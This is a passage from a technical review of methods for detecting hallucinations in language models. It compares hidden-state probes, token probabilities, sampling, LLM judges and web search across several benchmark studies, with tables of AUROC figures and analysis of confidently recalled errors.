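*OpenHalDet* covers newer models and a wider range of tasks. Its 17 datasets include trivia, summaries, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Each model wrote its own answers, GPT-4o-mini labelled them, and the researchers left out refusals. The table shows the average AUROC over all datasets for eight of the 16 detectors.

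| Detector | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.757 | 0.733 |
| MIND (probe) | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.742 | 0.757 |
| Self-assessment | 0.672 | 0.697 | 0.718 | 0.706 |
| Perplexity | 0.664 | 0.732 | 0.648 | 0.686 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 0.679 | 0.696 | 0.625 | 0.622 |
| EigenScore | 0.651 | 0.623 | 0.609 | 0.613 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.621 | 0.603 | 0.588 | 0.584 |
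| Stated confidence | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.595 | 0.618 |

MIND is a small neural network that uses the hidden state at the answer's last token and its average over the whole answer. For each model, the best probe scored 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the best method without a probe.

The paper emphasises averages over families of detectors, which give a different impression. For Llama 3.2 3B, methods that use hidden states averaged 0.659, slightly less than methods that use token probabilities (0.665) or only text (0.661). The paper correctly concludes that more access to a model doesn't guarantee better detection, but the hidden-state average includes some very weak methods, and an operator would choose one good detector rather than a whole family.

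Semantic entropy did much worse here than in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, where it averaged 0.790. The implementation may be part of the reason. It weights each of five sampled answers by its full sequence probability, without adjusting for length. If one answer has a log probability of −20 and another −30, the first gets about 22,000 times as much weight. One sample can then get nearly all the weight, and the entropy will be close to zero even if the samples disagree. Counting the answers in each cluster would avoid this problem.

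The evaluation method also somewhat inflates the AUROCs of all the weaker scores. The software uses the test labels to decide whether high values of a score indicate wrong or right answers, so no AUROC can be below 0.5. On one of the programming datasets, which has only 33 test answers, a useless score would have an average AUROC of about 0.59.

### When hidden states add to token probabilities

The advantage of probes over token probabilities depends heavily on the dataset. The next table compares SAPLMA with perplexity on seven of the datasets in *OpenHalDet*.

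| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity | Llama 3.1 8B, SAPLMA | Qwen3 8B, perplexity | Qwen3 8B, SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.910 | 0.917 | 0.757 | 0.854 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.616 | 0.769 | 0.632 | 0.857 |
| SQuAD, with passages | 0.756 | 0.887 | 0.606 | 0.838 |
| RAGTruth | 0.708 | 0.780 | 0.690 | 0.734 |
| News summaries | 0.644 | 0.666 | 0.553 | 0.650 |
| Tool use | 0.832 | 0.932 | 0.786 | 0.898 |
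| Multilingual reading | 0.692 | 0.682 | 0.599 | 0.635 |

On TriviaQA, probing the hidden states gave almost no advantage for Llama, whose token probabilities already separated right from wrong answers well. For Qwen3, the probe led by 0.10 on the same questions. Both models showed the largest gains on TruthfulQA and SQuAD. This version of SQuAD includes questions that the passage doesn't answer. A probe can learn to recognise these questions, while the model may still write a fluent answer with high token probabilities. The TruthfulQA result is less certain because the test set has only about 150 answers.

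A smaller study, *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026), compared linear probes with a confidence score based on the answer's token probabilities, adjusted for length. It tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions. The confidence score had the higher AUROC for all five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Qwen2.5 7B, it reached 0.752, compared with 0.671 for the probe, even though the probe's figure was the best from five positions in the text.

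Differences in the amount of training data may explain much of the conflict. Roy and colleagues trained each probe on about 400 answers, while *OpenHalDet* trained its TriviaQA probes on nearly 6,000. A separate test in *OpenHalDet* also suggests this. It used at most 100 examples from each of four datasets, which left about 60 for training, and SAPLMA's average AUROC was 0.583, compared with 0.773 for perplexity. On the full datasets, SAPLMA scored higher than perplexity, at 0.725 to 0.673. The small runs had only about 20 test answers each, so their figures are rough, but a gap that large is unlikely to be entirely due to chance.

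Unlike token probabilities, probes can also give a warning before the model answers. In Roy and colleagues' tests, a probe on the hidden state just before the answer had an AUROC of 0.630 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.663 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. These values are modest, but such a warning could trigger a search before the user sees a wrong answer.

Roy and colleagues also tried to correct errors by shifting the hidden state along the direction the probe had found. They tested six strengths of shift on each of the seven models, and none of the wrong answers became right. The direction may accompany errors without causing them, or changing a single layer at a single position may be too crude. A probe can still be useful for detecting errors even if it doesn't provide a way to correct them.

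### The cost of labels and computation

The comparisons between probes and other scores are unequal. *OpenHalDet* trained SAPLMA and MIND on correctness labels for 60 percent of each dataset and tested them on another part of the same dataset, although MIND originally needed no correctness labels. Perplexity and SelfCheckGPT received no labels for training.

This comparison is right for an operator who has thousands of labelled answers to the same kind of question, but it overstates what a probe would achieve for anyone else. A fairer test would also include a simple classifier trained with the same labels on perplexity, answer length and the question's wording, but *OpenHalDet* doesn't include one.

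Probes and token probabilities need less computation than other detectors once the labels exist. The table shows how long *OpenHalDet* took to score up to 100 answers from Llama 3.2 3B, including the time to generate any extra text.

| Detector | Seconds per 100 answers | Extra answers or assessments per question |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 0 |
| Stated confidence | 10.9 | 1 |
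| Self-assessment | 173.9 | 1 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | 441.1 | 5 |
| Semantic entropy | 443.8 | 5 |

Sampling took almost 100 times as long as perplexity. Self-assessment was slow because the model wrote an average of 68 tokens before its verdict. The version of P(True) that reads the probability of a single token would take much less time. The times don't include labelling the training answers, which could be the largest expense for a probe.

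### Recognising false claims without a search

Vazhentsev and colleagues tested 18 methods, and the probes mostly could not rely on labels from the test dataset. Each detector received one claim, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris", without the question or the rest of the answer. The nine datasets contained claims that fact-checkers had investigated, template sentences about cities and companies, and claims written by language models. The researchers excluded sampling methods because those need the original question.

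In seven of the nine datasets, the claims came from people, templates or other models. The other two contain claims from answers by Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models tested. Because the averages count every dataset equally, they mostly measure whether a model can recognise a false statement from another source. This task is related to predicting its own errors but may be easier, since the model might never have made many of these mistakes itself.

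INTRA, the probe that Vazhentsev and colleagues introduced, works in four steps:

1. At each layer l, combine the hidden states h₁ to h_N of the claim's tokens into a weighted average. The weight of token i is exp(θ·hᵢ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. Training sets the numbers in θ, so that the probe can give more weight to informative words.
2. Apply a linear classifier to this average to get p_l, the layer's estimate of the probability that the claim is true.
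3. Put the estimates from different layers on a common scale according to their ranks. Otherwise 0.7 from one layer could mean something different from 0.7 at another.
4. Combine the rescaled estimates q(p_l), with weights β_l and a constant b learned from a separate part of the training data:

truth score = β₁₁ q(p₁₁) + β₁₂ q(p₁₂) + … + β₂₂ q(p₂₂) + b

These are the layers for Llama 3.1 8B. A low truth score means a high hallucination score. The researchers trained INTRA and most of the other probes only on claims from PopQA, whose questions vary in how well known their subjects are. The PopQA test claims had different subjects and question templates from the training claims.

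The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, with PopQA reported separately from the average of the other eight datasets. The last row shows a much larger model.

| Method | PopQA | Other eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.782 | 0.708 |
| Stated verdict | 0.728 | 0.749 |
| SAPLMA | 0.886 | 0.679 |
| INTRA | 0.893 | 0.762 |
| Stated verdict with web search | 0.728 | 0.783 |
| GPT-4.1, no search | 0.847 | 0.839 |

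SAPLMA scored 0.10 higher than sequence probability on the dataset that supplied its training labels, but 0.03 lower on the others. INTRA still scored 0.05 higher than sequence probability on those other datasets, so some of what it had learned carried over. It beat asking the model for a verdict by only 0.013.

The comparison may also underrate the verdicts, which might have done better with a graded score. The published prompt calls for a short explanation followed by "TRUE" or "FALSE", not a degree of confidence. A doubtful "TRUE" therefore gets the same score as a firm one, and AUROC gives half credit when a correct and an incorrect answer tie.

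INTRA's advantage also varied between models. Averaged over all nine datasets, it was the best of the methods that don't use search for Llama 3.1 8B (0.777) and Ministral 8B (0.728). For Phi-4 mini, INTRA reached 0.695, while a simpler probe based on the difference between the average hidden states of true and false claims reached 0.733. That probe was among the worst methods for Ministral, at 0.587.

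### What a web search adds

Vazhentsev and colleagues measured the value of outside evidence by asking each model for its verdict again with the top five web search results in the prompt. This raised the average AUROC over the three models from 0.720 to 0.775. INTRA averaged 0.733, a gain about a quarter as large.

The paper's claim that INTRA matches the version with search holds only for Llama, where both scored 0.777. The version with search scored 0.05 higher for Ministral and 0.07 higher for Phi-4. The tie for Llama depends on PopQA, where INTRA had training labels. On the other eight datasets, the version with search scored 0.02 higher.

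Search helped Llama only on two datasets of claims that fact-checkers had investigated. It raised AUROC from 0.629 to 0.744 on the English set, AVeriTeC, and from 0.519 to 0.733 on the multilingual set, X-Fact. On the other seven datasets, search made no difference or slightly lowered AUROC. Many of those contain simple facts about cities, companies and well-known people, which Llama had probably already learned. The gains on AVeriTeC and X-Fact may be partly an artefact, because a web search can find the published fact-check. Search would help less with a claim that nobody has investigated.

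Search results helped Ministral on more datasets. Its AUROC on PopQA rose from 0.64 to 0.76, and it also improved on claims taken from long answers. Search also brought the three models' averages closer together, from a range of 0.691 to 0.747 without it to a range of 0.765 to 0.782 with it. This is consistent with search helping most when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

A larger model can also supply that knowledge. GPT-4.1 averaged 0.840 without search, higher than any of the small models with search. But on X-Fact it scored only 0.628, well below Llama's 0.733 with search results.

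These figures probably understate what retrieval can do. The small models used five short extracts, while a more thorough system could read whole pages and search again when the extracts are inconclusive. Searching is also slower. Each claim took 0.95 seconds with search, 0.25 seconds for a verdict without it, and 0.056 seconds with INTRA.

#### Rare subjects and other languages

Vazhentsev and colleagues divided the PopQA claims into five groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. INTRA had the highest AUROC in every group. The stated verdict did relatively well on rare subjects, while sequence probability failed on the rarest ones and improved with popularity. Sequence probability may fail on rare subjects because an obscure name is improbable whether or not the claim about it is true, so the score would partly measure how obscure the name is.

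INTRA's result on rare subjects comes from the dataset that supplied its training labels, so it may not hold elsewhere. On another dataset, with claims about subjects that people ask about but Wikipedia doesn't cover, INTRA and the stated verdict scored almost the same, at 0.735 and 0.738.

No method without search worked well across languages. On X-Fact, which has claims in 25 languages, INTRA's AUROC for Llama was 0.571, and the models refused to give a verdict on as many as 58 percent of non-English inputs. The best method differed by language. Claim-conditioned probability scored highest for Indonesian (0.67) and Romanian (0.71), INTRA for Georgian (0.64), perplexity for Tamil (0.69) and sequence probability for Portuguese (0.59).

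These results are too weak a basis for choosing a different detector for each language. The dataset had only 1,131 claims after filtering, and the highest of five noisy results will usually be above average by luck alone. The significance test compared each winner with the average of the others at a lenient 10 percent threshold, and it didn't correct for picking the winner after seeing the results.

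### A stronger model as the detector

A company can also ask a separate, more capable model whether the answer is right. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested this for answers based on supplied documents in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026). Their new dataset, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers from three models, with documents of up to 94,000 characters. People labelled every sentence, and an answer counts as unfaithful if the document contradicts or fails to support any of its factual content.

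The table gives the F1 score of the flags on TRIVIA+ and the question-answering part of RAGTruth. The last row is calculated from the share of unfaithful answers in each test set.

| Detector | TRIVIA+ | RAGTruth questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned on labels | 0.663 | 0.671 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.675 | 0.346 |
| Flagging every answer | 0.52 | 0.31 |

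With only instructions and no labelled examples, the judge beat the fine-tuned model on TRIVIA+ but lost to it on RAGTruth. Adding three labelled examples to the judge's prompt changed its F1 by about 0.01 or less. Chen and colleagues chose the thresholds for the fine-tuned model and SelfCheckGPT to maximise F1. The judge answers only yes or no, so it has no threshold to adjust, and the comparison slightly favours the other two methods. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far more capable than Mistral 7B, so the result doesn't show that judging is better than fine-tuning when both use the same model.

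On RAGTruth, SelfCheckGPT was barely better than flagging everything. In this version, Claude generated the samples but other models had written the answers, so the score measured whether Claude would have answered the same way rather than whether the original model was uncertain. ReDeEP, which does use a model's internal signals, reached only 0.535 on TRIVIA+ with Llama 2 7B. It could not process the documents for between 14 and 22 percent of the answers because they were too long.

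Every detector did worse on long documents. The judge's F1 fell from 0.722 on medium-length documents to 0.621 on those longer than 5,000 characters, and the fine-tuned model's fell further, from 0.702 to 0.504. F1 depends on the base rate, so some of these changes could reflect a different share of unfaithful answers among the long documents.

The choice of labels matters even more when the detector is itself a judge. Against the human labels, the judge's verdicts were 74.9 percent accurate. When Chen and colleagues used an LLM's verdicts as the correctness labels instead, the F1 of the judge with three examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929, although its output hadn't changed. Testing an LLM judge against another LLM judge's labels may therefore mostly measure how often the two agree.

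TRIVIA+ measures faithfulness to a document, so it doesn't show that a judge can detect factual errors without one. The GPT-4.1 result on single claims addresses that question more directly, and the stronger model had a clear advantage there. *OpenHalDet* tested only models that assess their own answers, so it doesn't show whether a separate judge would have beaten the probes.

### Long answers

Vazhentsev and colleagues included more than 36,000 claims from long answers that Llama 3.1 8B wrote about subjects outside Wikipedia. A larger Llama model checked each claim against evidence. UHead was the best small-model detector on these claims, with an AUROC of 0.742, just ahead of the stated verdict and INTRA. Its developers had trained it on long answers, using the model's attention weights and token probabilities. It did poorly on claims made from templates, scoring 0.616 on cities and 0.545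 on another set of simple facts.

Web search did not help Llama here, as its AUROC was 0.710 with search results and 0.738 without. Five short extracts may contain little about an obscure subject, or may describe something else with the same name. GPT-4.1 reached an AUROC of 0.818 without search.

The test also left out some of the hardest claims, those that a reader couldn't check without context, such as "He rose to international fame." This excluded 21 percent of the claims about obscure subjects and 55 percent of those in another set taken from long answers. Real answers contain many such claims, so a detector used in practice would have to rewrite them or use the surrounding text, and each rewrite could introduce an error.

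Errors did not become steadily more common toward the end of the answers, and the detectors did not become less accurate there. INTRA was better than the stated verdict at most positions in answers with up to six claims, but usually worse in answers with seven to twelve. There were too few longer answers to compare the two.

Liang and Wang trained and tested their probe on the same kind of answers from the same model, so its AUROC of 0.953 for finding false names, dates and citations in long answers can be compared with the PopQA results but not with these.

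Agnimo and colleagues recommend different methods for scoring a whole answer, depending on access to the model. If only text is available, they suggest measuring how often sampled answers contradict each other. This was useful for short questions and long encyclopedic answers, but less useful for checking faithfulness to documents and for questions about things that don't exist.

### Larger and newer models

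Nearly all the evidence on probes and token probabilities comes from small open models. The largest model in these comparisons is Llama 3.3 70B, which *OpenHalDet* tested on seven datasets. The table compares average AUROC for this model and Llama 3.1 8B on those seven datasets.

| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| MIND (probe) | 0.763 | 0.796 |
| Perplexity | 0.739 | 0.718 |
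| Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.707 |

The probe remained the best of the three, and stated confidence did almost as well as perplexity. For the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, stated confidence averaged only 0.610. This suggests that stated confidence predicts errors better in larger models, although the three models also differ in their training, and two of the datasets are very small.

Only the companies that run the leading closed models could use the probes that did best here on those models. Outsiders have to rely on the model's stated confidence, repeated sampling, a search or a second model, and sometimes token probabilities.

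The closed models in these studies, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old, and they checked text that people or other models had written. The results indicate that a capable model can be a good checker, but they don't measure how well its confidence predicts its own mistakes. A stronger model makes fewer errors about common facts, and the errors that remain may be harder for it to recognise.

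A reasoning model writes out long working before it answers. Once it has reached a result, it may copy that result into the final answer with a probability close to 1, even if the working contains a mistake. Scoring only the final answer could therefore miss uncertainty in the working, while scoring the whole text would include hundreds of tokens that are irrelevant to whether the answer is true. Sampling several answers avoids this choice, but the model has to repeat its working for every extra answer.

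## Errors that a model recalls as if they were facts

An AUROC computed over all wrong answers can hide a kind of error that the detector almost never finds. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe one such kind in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They hypothesize that hidden states and token probabilities mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it learned about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. If so, a detector that relies on these signals should catch answers the model makes up because it lacks knowledge, but miss wrong answers it recalls the way it recalls a fact.

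The paper's example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. A model can use that association to complete both "Barack Obama studied in the city of" and "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The paper treats "Chicago" as correct in the first sentence and wrong in the second, since Obama was born in Honolulu. (He taught in Chicago and studied elsewhere, but the argument works equally well with "taught".) If the model arrives at "Chicago" the same way both times, a probe may have little basis for distinguishing the correct answer from the error. By contrast, a model that has learned nothing about a person called Brenda Johnston may name Portland as her birthplace, but her name contributes little to that guess.

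### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

To test this, Cheang and colleagues took facts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth from Wikidata, a public database. They turned each fact into an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the father of [person] is", and let Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete it. Both were base models, which have had no training in following instructions. After marking each answer right or wrong, they sorted the wrong ones:

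1. Record the model's probabilities for the next token.
2. Run the same prompt again with attention from the person's name blocked, so that later positions can't draw on it.
3. Measure how far the probabilities moved, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
4. Average this divergence over all the correct answers, and use the average as a threshold.
5. Call a wrong answer associated if its divergence is above the threshold, and unassociated otherwise.

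If P is a token's probability before the blocking, Q its probability afterward and M the average of the two, the divergence is a sum over all tokens:

divergence = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

It is 0 if the blocking changes nothing, and 0.69 if the two sets of probabilities have no token in common.

Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors, so 16 percent of its errors were associated. The share for Mistral was 14 percent. The threshold is strict because it is the average for correct answers, and many correct answers must fall below it. Some "unassociated" errors therefore depend on the person's name as much as many correct answers do.

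### How well detectors find each type

For each type of error, the researchers trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors, and tested them on 200 of each. The table shows the AUROC.

| Score | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probe, person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
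| Probe, attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Token probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The best probe reached only 0.69 on Llama's associated errors, even though these were the only errors in its training data. With a cut-off of 0.5, it caught 60 percent of them and falsely flagged 32 percent of the correct answers. The corresponding probe for unassociated errors caught 87 percent and falsely flagged 7.5 percent.

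Popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, did almost as well as the probes on Llama's unassociated errors. The probes may largely be detecting unfamiliar names on these errors.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama to refuse questions on which it had made unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, the tuned model refused 82 percent of those the original model had answered with unassociated errors, but only 28 percent of those it had answered with associated errors. The latter rate was close to the 29.5 percent refused among questions the original model had answered correctly.

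### How much of the result the sorting builds in

Finding that associated errors depend on the subject is circular if researchers define them that way, as Cheang and colleagues acknowledge. They respond that they also corrupted the hidden states at the person's name and at the last token, which they had not used for sorting. Both changes strongly affected correct answers and associated errors, but affected unassociated errors much less.

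This check is not fully independent, because corrupting a name and blocking attention to it both measure how much the answer depends on the name. Two other findings are more convincing and involve no intervention. The hidden states at the person's name were about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but in the middle layers they were around 5 percent smaller for unassociated errors. Associated errors and correct answers were also both more common for popular people.

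The sorting may also partly explain token probability's result, because it tends to select confident answers. Suppose that with the name blocked, a model gives three candidates a probability of one third each. The divergence is 0.18 if its original probabilities were 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, but only 0.002 if they were 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Associated errors all have above-average divergence, but the correct answers they are compared with include some with low divergence and probably low confidence. Token probability might have an AUROC above 0.49 if associated errors were compared only with correct answers above the same threshold.

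The probes' weak results are harder to explain this way. Sorting makes associated errors resemble correct answers in how much they depend on the subject, but it doesn't remove any other difference between true and false answers. A probe that could detect such a difference would still have done well. The objection applies more to the high figures for unassociated errors, because the sorting itself separates most of them from typical correct answers.

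### What the overall AUROC hides

For a fixed score such as token probability, the overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two types of error, weighted by their shares. This follows from counting pairs: every wrong answer, whatever its type, is compared with the same set of right answers. If s is the share of errors that are associated:

overall AUROC = s × AUROC for associated errors + (1 − s) × AUROC for unassociated errors

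For token probability on Llama, this gives 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86, or about 0.80. That overall score looks good, although the detector ranks associated errors no better than chance. A detector with an AUROC of 0.80 on both types of error would have the same overall score.

The share of errors that are associated also depends on what people ask about. For questions about the most popular people in the dataset, 52 percent of Llama's answers were correct, 14 percent were associated errors and 34 percent were unassociated errors. Associated errors made up 14 of every 48 errors, or 29 percent, so the overall AUROC would be about 0.75. For the least popular people, the share was about 1 percent, which would give an overall AUROC of 0.86. These figures assume that the AUROC for each error type is the same in every group, which nobody has checked. If users mostly ask about well-known subjects,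 the detector will score higher on a test set of mostly obscure subjects than it does in use.

The formula applies to a single trained probe, so it can't combine the two probe results in the table, which come from different probes.

### Correct answers that a model holds but does not give

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found evidence in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* that a model's hidden states contain more information about truth than its answers reveal. They trained probes on the tokens that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.85 at these tokens, compared with 0.76 at the end of the question and 0.71 at the last token of the response. They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. On questions that the model usually got wrong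 but sometimes got right, this raised accuracy by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) made the idea more precise. They measure a model's knowledge of a fact by how often a score ranks a right answer above a wrong answer to the same question, which is AUROC computed separately for each question. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its hidden states does better on this measure than any score based on its output probabilities. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and added the correct answer if the model had not produced it. Averaged over three models, a probe trained on the hidden states did 40 percent better, in relative terms, than the best output-based score. The relative gap was 57 percent for Gemma 2 9B and 14 percent for Llama 3 8B.

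One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table shows Gemma's scores for six answers, where a higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct.

| Answer | Correct? | Sequence probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
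| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Sequence probability ranks the correct answer higher in three pairs, P(True) in five, and the probe in all eight. Yet Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. On 9 percent of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The dataset supplied those missing answers, so a difference in form between them and the model's own answers could have helped the probe in some cases.

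This knowledge is hard to use. When the probe chose among the 1,000 samples, average accuracy rose only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent, partly because the samples often did not include the correct answer.

### Whether the two findings conflict

Gekhman and colleagues compare answers to the same question, whereas Cheang and colleagues compare answers to different questions, as a detector has to. A score that works for one comparison can fail for the other. Suppose the hallucination scores for Obama's birthplace are 0.2 for Honolulu and 0.3 for Chicago, and those for the author of an obscure book are 0.5 for the right name and 0.7 for a wrong one. The answers are ranked correctly within each question. But if the model answers "Chicago" to the first question and names the right author in the second, the wrong answer gets the lower hallucination score. The Volvo example has the same problem, because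 a user who distrusted any answer with a probe value below 0.5 would reject all six, including the two correct ones.

The probe's training data also matters, because most of the right answers a model writes are to questions it knows the answer to, and most of the wrong ones are to questions it doesn't. Gekhman and colleagues point out that a probe trained on such answers may learn only to recognise whether the model knows the answer, which is close to what Cheang and colleagues report. Gekhman and colleagues did not test this, but they tried to avoid it by training on questions the model could answer, pairing its usual correct answer with a wrong one sampled at high temperature.

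The probes on associated errors may also have missed some of the available information. Cheang and colleagues describe the last token as the point where the model is about to answer, whereas Orgad and colleagues got their best results from the answer itself. A probe on the answer might do better than 0.69. But Orgad and colleagues' probes also had trouble with errors that a model repeats. They identified questions that drew many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90, but the AUROC for questions with one consistent wrong answer was only 0.59 to 0.67.

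*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a probe can respond to the match between question and answer. The researchers blocked attention from the key words of the question, which changed some of a probe's predictions but not others. The predictions that changed mostly concerned popular subjects and facts the model had learned. The same group of predictions often flipped when the researchers swapped in the subject of another question, making a correct answer wrong, so these predictions depend on more than the answer alone. But a randomly chosen subject usually has no connection to the answer. A probe could detect that kind of mismatch and still miss a wrong answer that is strongly associated with the subject, as Chicago is with Obama.

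The findings are compatible. Hidden states contain some information about which answer is right, but the probes tested so far can't reliably use it to distinguish a recalled error on one question from a recalled fact on another.

### High-confidence errors in later work

Associated errors overlap with high-confidence errors but aren't the same, because a model can be confident without relying on the subject. Cheang and colleagues didn't check whether the model could have given the right answer under another prompt.

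*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that answers wrongly has the correct answer stored. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when told to be truthful and accurate. Adjusting the activity of 48 of a model's attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens, corrected 13 to 21 percent of such errors, but only 5 to 7 percent of errors on questions the model never got right. The difference suggests that the model did have the correct answers stored in the first group. Roy and colleagues, who corrected no errors, had changed only one layer at one position and had not separated the two groups. Simhi and colleagues also found that, on errors made with high certainty, certainty-based methods did much worse than their overall accuracy suggested, while probes did only slightly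 worse.

Repeated errors can be far more common than 16 percent. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers per question and called an error repeated if at least two agreed. Between 59 and 77 percent of errors by Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B were repeated. Across four models and three question sets, disagreement between samples detected repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.34 to 0.55 and varying errors with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96. On trivia questions, 77 percent of Qwen's errors were repeated, so the AUROC for all its errors was only 0.62, the weighted average of 0.515 for repeated errors and 0.948 for varying ones.

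That gap is largely circular, as Darshan and colleagues acknowledge, because agreement both defines the groups and provides the score. When they instead measured differences in meaning between the full responses, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.26, but this measure still uses the same samples. A stricter test used only information from generating a single answer, which was possible with two models that write by gradually filling in masked text. Repeated errors were still harder to detect in all six tests, though the difference was statistically significant in only four. The AUROC for repeated errors rose to between 0.60 and 0.79, so they were somewhat detectable.

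Training a model to follow instructions seems to make confident errors much more common. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five base models with their instruction-tuned versions on more than 20,000 questions. Errors with an average token probability of at least 0.95 became 10 to 35 times as common. For Mistral 7B, they rose from 97 to 1,366, while correct answers at that level rose from 2,378 to 4,133, so the share of these confident answers that were wrong rose from 4 to 25 percent. Removing the chat format from the prompt reduced the increase but did not eliminate it.

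Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 on base models to 0.51 on tuned ones. The 0.51 is lower than the 0.58 to 0.62 in *OpenHalDet*, perhaps because Huang and colleagues describe sampling only for confident errors. These errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 page views a month, not for the most popular ones, so tuned models may give confident answers about people they barely know. If so, token probability could score lower on a chat model's unassociated errors than the 0.86 measured on a base model.

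*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on difficult multiple-choice science questions. On 77 percent of cases, the model gave the same answer in at least 80 percent of samples. Of these highly consistent answers, 48 percent were wrong, compared with 52 percent of its majority answers overall. Consistency was therefore almost useless for predicting correctness, though part of the consistency came from a preference for certain answer positions, which wouldn't arise in open questions. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) studies newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and reports that their stated confidence is usually lower for wrong answers but often still high.

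### Whether outside evidence or a second model catches them

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) argues that without external knowledge, a detector can measure only a model's confidence or consistency. The results on hidden knowledge suggest this claim is too strong for probes, but it describes token probability and sampling well. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against outside sources, though they didn't test whether this finds associated errors.

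A web search would probably catch many of these errors, because associated errors are most common for popular people, whose basic facts are easy to look up. But the checker has to read what a page says about how the person and the answer are related. A search for Obama and Chicago will return many pages that mention both, and a checker that relied on shared words could take them as support for the answer. Web search raised average AUROC in Vazhentsev and colleagues' comparison, but they did not divide the errors by type, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from recalled errors.

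A second model helps if it has learned different associations. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) runs one model's answer through a second model and measures how probable the tokens are under the second model. In the paper's example, Llama 3 8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5 7B assigns that year a low probability. On a broad multiple-choice test, the second model's perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty.

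Results on trivia questions were mixed. When Qwen2.5 7B answered without supporting text and Llama 3 8B checked the answers, the checker's perplexity scored 0.748, below the 0.823 from Qwen's own uncertainty. When a smaller Llama model answered and Llama 3 8B checked, the checker's perplexity scored 0.938, above the 0.851 from the answering model's own uncertainty.

Evidence on how often two models share an error is also mixed. Simhi and colleagues examined questions that two models could both answer and found that the models' sets of prompt-induced errors overlapped by only 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical sets. Ding, however, found that GPT-4.1 and the two smaller of three Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would explain. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text. If Obama's name often appears beside Chicago in that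 text, a second model may assign the wrong birthplace as high a probability as the first did.
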